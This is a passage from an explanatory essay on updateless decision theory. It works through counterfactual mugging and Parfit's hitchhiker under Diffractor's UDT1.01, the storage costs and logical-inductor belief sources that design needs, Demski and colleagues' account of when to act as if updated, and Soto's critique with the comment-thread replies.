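If the coin lands heads and Omega predicted payment, λ is 0.5 and b is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. Paying scores 0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950. If Omega predicted refusal, λ is 0.5 but b is 0, so refusing scores 0. The agent therefore prefers to pay, as it did before the flip. With an ordinary update, which discards b and divides by λ, the agent would instead be choosing between losing $100 and losing nothing.

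In Parfit's hitchhiker, λ changes as well. If the driver predicted payment, the agent reaches town with probability 0.99, and b is 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,000. Paying scores 0.99 × (−$1,000) − $10,000 = −$10,990. If she predicted refusal, λ is 0.01, b is −$990,000, and refusing scores −$990,000. Both scores match the values from before the journey.

The Nirvana device fails if the driver never makes a mistake. An agent that she expects to refuse then never reaches town, so it can never contradict her prediction by paying. The environment in which she predicted refusal remains a possible worst case for both policies, and both score −$1,000,000. The device works again if there is even a tiny chance that she rescues such an agent by mistake.

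To calculate λ and b, the agent needs to know its policy in the situations it didn't reach, but not what it will do from now on. It also needs a set of environments that already pairs each prediction with the right acts. The update therefore preserves dependences the agent knows about, but doesn't reveal new ones.

### How much must the agent store?

An agent that keeps λ and b can ignore many details about the other branches, and Diffractor uses this to reduce what the agent has to store. In its most general form, the model needs a probability for every combination of a policy, a history and the next observation. With two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, the number of these probabilities has more than 300 digits.

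The agent needs to record far fewer numbers if we assume that changing how likely it is to take an action in one situation changes the probabilities of later observations in proportion. It then only needs to record how its behavior in each situation affects every other situation. This requires on the order of |A||O|²ⁿ numbers, where |A| is the number of actions, |O| the number of observations and n the number of steps. In the example, that is 2 × 2²⁰, or about 2.1 million.

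An agent can reduce storage further by not recording where each effect occurs. Its past selves then track only how later actions affect their own expected utility and the probabilities they need. This takes on the order of |A||O|ⁿ numbers, or 2,048 in the example. Similarly, a person might know that refusing to reveal secrets serves them well overall without knowing which situations it improves. They could learn this from experience, but only if similar situations recur.

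The requirement still grows exponentially, and at 20 steps the less demanding method also needs about 2.1 million numbers. Diffractor suggests that grouping similar situations could make the problem manageable, but doesn't know of a principled way to do it.

### Questions the earlier self never considered

UDT1.01 also needs a source for its beliefs, and logical inductors are an obvious candidate. But an agent that consults an earlier self will often ask about something that self never considered. On day n, an ordinary logical inductor has prices for only polynomially many statements in n, while there are exponentially many questions of the form "how would taking this action in that situation affect my expected utility?" The earlier beliefs therefore have to be a procedure that can answer new questions, not just a list of prices.

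Answering a new question takes some thought, which could bring back the knowledge the agent was trying to set aside. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* proposes giving the earlier self thinking time in proportion to the length of the question. The earlier self could then think for about 12 units of time about the trillionth digit of pi and 15 about the quadrillionth, far too little to calculate either. But if Omega bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent can see the answer as soon as it reads the number, so it refuses to pay.

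If Omega spends several months specifying the billionth digit of pi by saying "1 + 1 + 1 …", the agent has time to calculate the digit while it listens, so under this rule it keeps its money. The post accepts this odd result.

An ordinary logical inductor also can't answer one question in isolation, because a trader may base a bet on the price of any other statement. The post solves this by putting each statement in a room of an imaginary hotel with infinitely many floors, on the floor that matches the statement's length. Traders start at the bottom and carry their money up. On each floor, they may look only at prices from that floor or below, and from the same day or earlier. Each floor has finitely many rooms, so the agent can work out any price from a finite number of others. Traders can't overspend, because they can bet only the money they brought up or left on that floor the day before.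 The agent can therefore reconstruct what its earlier self would have believed about a new question.

This leaves the design incomplete. Diffractor reports being unable to plug a logical inductor directly into UDT1.01, and calls the assumptions behind the procedure's optimality worryingly strong. Diffractor planned ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but by December 2025 the sequence's page listed only five.

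### When to act as if one had updated

Demski and colleagues take a different approach to the problem of bad early beliefs. They ask when an updateless agent should behave as though it had updated. They illustrate the answer with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice flips before the real one.

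Suppose that on tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same practice flips. The agent should then use those flips to estimate the bias, and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After 20 practice flips that all land heads, that probability is 21/22, so a policy of paying would lose $5 on average and the agent should refuse.

Suppose instead that Omega considers every sequence of practice flips the agent might have seen, and pays $100 with the total probability that the agent would have given up the money. Paying after one sequence then also raises the agent's chance of being paid after all the others. For a sequence with probability s, paying costs at most $10 × s and brings in $50 × s, since tails has a probability of 1/2 before any practice flips. The agent should therefore pay even after seeing 20 heads.

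So the agent should update on the practice flips exactly when Omega does. More generally, it can safely treat its own branch as the only one if its choice has a negligible effect on the value and probability of every other branch. If this also held for calculations, an updateless agent could use most of what it works out and return to its early beliefs only when another branch depended on its choice.

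To apply this to calculations, the agent needs a precise account of what it observes when it thinks. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the full list of its beliefs as the observation, so that a policy assigns an action to each possible list. But a statement describing all the beliefs an inductor might have tomorrow is far longer than any statement it assigns a probability to today. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat that extends the inductor's beliefs to these long statements. The proposal requires the agent's probability for any statement today to equal the average of the probabilities it might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. For example, an agent that gives "the digit is odd" a probability of 0.5 today might expect to give it either 0.9 or 0.1 tomorrow, with equal probability.

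This makes each day's thinking look like an ordinary Bayesian update, but an agent can also meet the requirement by being certain that its beliefs won't change. Any change would then be an event it had given a probability of zero. Demski and colleagues conclude that the agent needs further constraints and conjecture some, but haven't yet shown that these would be enough.

Their main aim is to show that an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself. They prove this for agents that choose one act at a time, without assuming that the agent can predict its own later actions. However, the proof assumes that the agent can estimate the value of its best later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. An agent that still has to think probably can't do this.

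### Should an agent update on its own reasoning?

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, doubts that any of these repairs can remove the conflict. An agent that lets its actions depend on new information can respond better to its circumstances, but it also gives other agents a way to manipulate it. Learning everything first and then deciding which information to use doesn't avoid this conflict. If the decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can still exploit the agent, and if the decision doesn't depend on it, the agent isn't using the information.

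The game of Chicken illustrates the danger. Suppose each player believes, before thinking much about the game, that there is a 50% chance the other would yield to someone committed to daring. With Aumann's payoffs, committing then appears to be worth 3.5, compared with a guaranteed 2 for yielding, so both players commit and both get 0. Further thought might have corrected their estimates, but each player has a reason to commit before the other does. Soto doesn't think greater intelligence guarantees that agents will avoid this outcome, because it also helps each agent find new ways to exploit the others.

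In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information. On his view, an agent learns by responding to news as its past self would have wanted, so knowing more can't harm it unless someone punishes it specifically for knowing. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and said he was simplifying when he called them "scared" of information. He objects that they must decide in advance how their actions will depend on what they learn, and that no rule for doing this works for all possible beliefs. Two agents with different early beliefs may therefore choose policies that clash. This seems to answer Yudkowsky's point, because the players in Chicken could keep learning after they commit and still get nothing.

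Another commenter questioned one of the main arguments for being updateless, which is the often-made claim that agents that update are inconsistent because they plan to pay Omega and then refuse. An agent that follows what philosophers call "sophisticated choice" predicts that it will refuse and plans accordingly, so it never departs from a plan. Dai replied that such an agent would still rewrite itself to pay if it could do so before the flip. This objection to updating is weaker than a charge of inconsistency, since it is only that the agent would prefer to be a different kind of agent.

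Another commenter proposed a compromise in which the agent updates on its computations but not on its observations. The agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would still pay in ordinary counterfactual mugging. It would refuse to pay if Omega used a digit of pi that the agent had worked out instead of a coin, but the commenter considered such cases too rare to matter.

One of Soto's two replies is that there is no sharp boundary between what an agent computes and what it observes, a point he traces to the philosopher W. V. Quine. A similar boundary, between a sum done in the head and one done on a calculator, comes up in *Operationalizing FDT*. A reader answered that computation and observation differ in principle, because an agent with unlimited computing power could settle every mathematical question it could compute but would still have to look to see how a coin had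 landed. This does distinguish mathematical facts from facts like how the coin landed, but an agent can also learn a mathematical fact by looking, as when it reads a digit of pi off a screen.

Soto's other reply is that some agents may still try to gain an advantage by committing before they have done the relevant thinking. The commenter accepted that an agent following the compromise would lose something in such cases, and suggested that it could make binding commitments when it needed to. Before it runs the leader's program, the follower in Dai's game could bind itself by publicly promising to copy the leader's move, and it needs very little thought to see that the promise is worthwhile. But in a complicated negotiation, an agent may need to think for a long time to work out which promise to make, and by then it may have learned what the other side will do.
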